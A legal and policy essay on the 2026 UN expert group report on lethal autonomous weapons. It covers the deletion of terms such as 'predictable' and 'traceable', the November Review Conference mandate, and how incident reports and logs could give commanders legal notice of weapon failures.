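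The word "predictable" is hard to apply without a qualifier because no weapon, not even a howitzer, is completely predictable, though adding one may look like an attempt to weaken the requirement. Australia gave the most useful account of what "sufficiently" should mean. Under that account, people must be able to predict and explain the system well enough to exercise their judgement and keep its functioning and effects within the law. This is fairly close to what a commander needs before a launch. However, each army would decide for itself whether its weapons met the standard.

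The United Kingdom also wanted to drop "traceable". It pointed out that the term usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not to tracing a strike to the person responsible. It considered this so close to explainability that a separate word was unnecessary. Reconstruction is still valuable for notice, because engineers who can replay a strike can tell whether the cause was one cracked lens or software that every other munition shares.

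Utrecht University's delegation argued that the text did not need the list of terms. Humanitarian law does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but an attacker must be able to foresee the effects of an attack to fulfil the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality. In Utrecht's view, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and those on understanding a weapon's capabilities covered explainability. Only traceability was poorly covered, so Utrecht proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how the weapon had functioned.

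### The report of 4 September

The adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The report is officially dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The difference is probably because the chair proposed on the last day to "stop the clock" and continue in the evening, according to the United Nations transcript.

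The final definition, which EJIL: Talk! reproduces, covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal results without an operator stepping in. The chair put on record that the deciding factor is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for.

Sari points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one moment to the next. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. If a munition gets its targets from one model of drone during testing and from another in battle, the error rate in the test report may describe a combination that the commander is not using.

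The report keeps part of what the deleted words were meant to achieve. The chair, presenting it the following week in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said that its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The report also requires control and human judgement, and contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

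Losing the word "predictable" probably matters less to commanders than it first appears. An officer who understands a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances has most of what the law of notice is concerned with, and governments had never agreed on how to measure predictability. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also removed the references to design and development, which may be a more serious loss, because the developers are the ones who know that the training photographs came from one summer. Legal reviews of new weapons remain in the report and could reveal such facts, but not necessarily to the commander.

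Conroy objects that people carefully planned some of the worst harm to civilians. This objection applies to the whole dispute, since a duty to make weapons predictable would not stop such attacks. Bans on particular uses would do more to prevent them, and the ICRC asked for a ban on weapons that a person's presence or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. Conroy's point is a good argument for adding such bans, but a weaker one against telling commanders how their weapons fail, because accidents also kill people.

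The report is not binding, and some governments wanted to keep it that way. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects a state's existing obligations. It also said that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that individual states should decide the forms and methods of control.

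### The Review Conference in November

The group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse its work and decide by consensus what to do next. By the middle of that conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots that Jurist cites. But the treaty's consensus rule lets a few states block the rest. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

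Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

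For at least the next two years, commanders will depend on existing law and whatever their own armed forces tell them. The new mandate gives governments time to work out what "understood" should require, but the states that resisted the word "predictable" can also resist a detailed answer.

### Notice or paperwork

Duties of this kind create notice if they bring specific and alarming information to the person who decides on a launch, in time to act on it. A general requirement that weapons be predictable would probably not do this, because officials could satisfy it with a certificate, and the commander would learn only that the weapon had passed. Training is more promising if it covers how the weapon fails, but a training requirement could also be met by showing commanders a sales video of successful strikes.

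Incident reports could do the most to give commanders notice, since one report can alert everyone who uses the same software. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents "that may involve violations" of humanitarian law. But when a munition misidentifies a truck, that is often not a violation. An army that reads the requirement narrowly could leave out the incidents from which commanders would learn the most about the software, along with every near miss.

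It would be better to require a report whenever a munition attacks something outside its intended target profile, whether or not anybody broke the law. The December wording also does not specify who should receive the reports. According to CNN's sources, after the strike on the school in Minab, only a handful of officers could read what investigators had learned, while others were still launching attacks. By contrast, when aviation regulators find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, they can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator of that type to deal with it.

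Utrecht's operational logs would make such reports more accurate, but a loitering munition would have to transmit its log before it explodes, and the enemy may be jamming the link. If no log arrived, the commander would at least learn that nobody knows what the munition hit.

Under *Čelebići*, information counts if it was available to the commander, so a failure report in the unit's files may be enough to give notice even if nobody read it. Under the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard, a rule that officers must check the latest reports before launch makes it easier to prove what a competent commander would have done. National regulations can have this effect without a treaty, and a non-binding text could too if armies wrote it into their manuals.

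Warnings can also fail if there are too many of them, as suggested by reports that officials ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A single page would be more useful than a long technical annex. It could list the software version, the known failures and the conditions in which they occur, and the commander would sign for it before each mission. Officers might well dislike this, because after signing they would find it very hard to claim that nobody had warned them.
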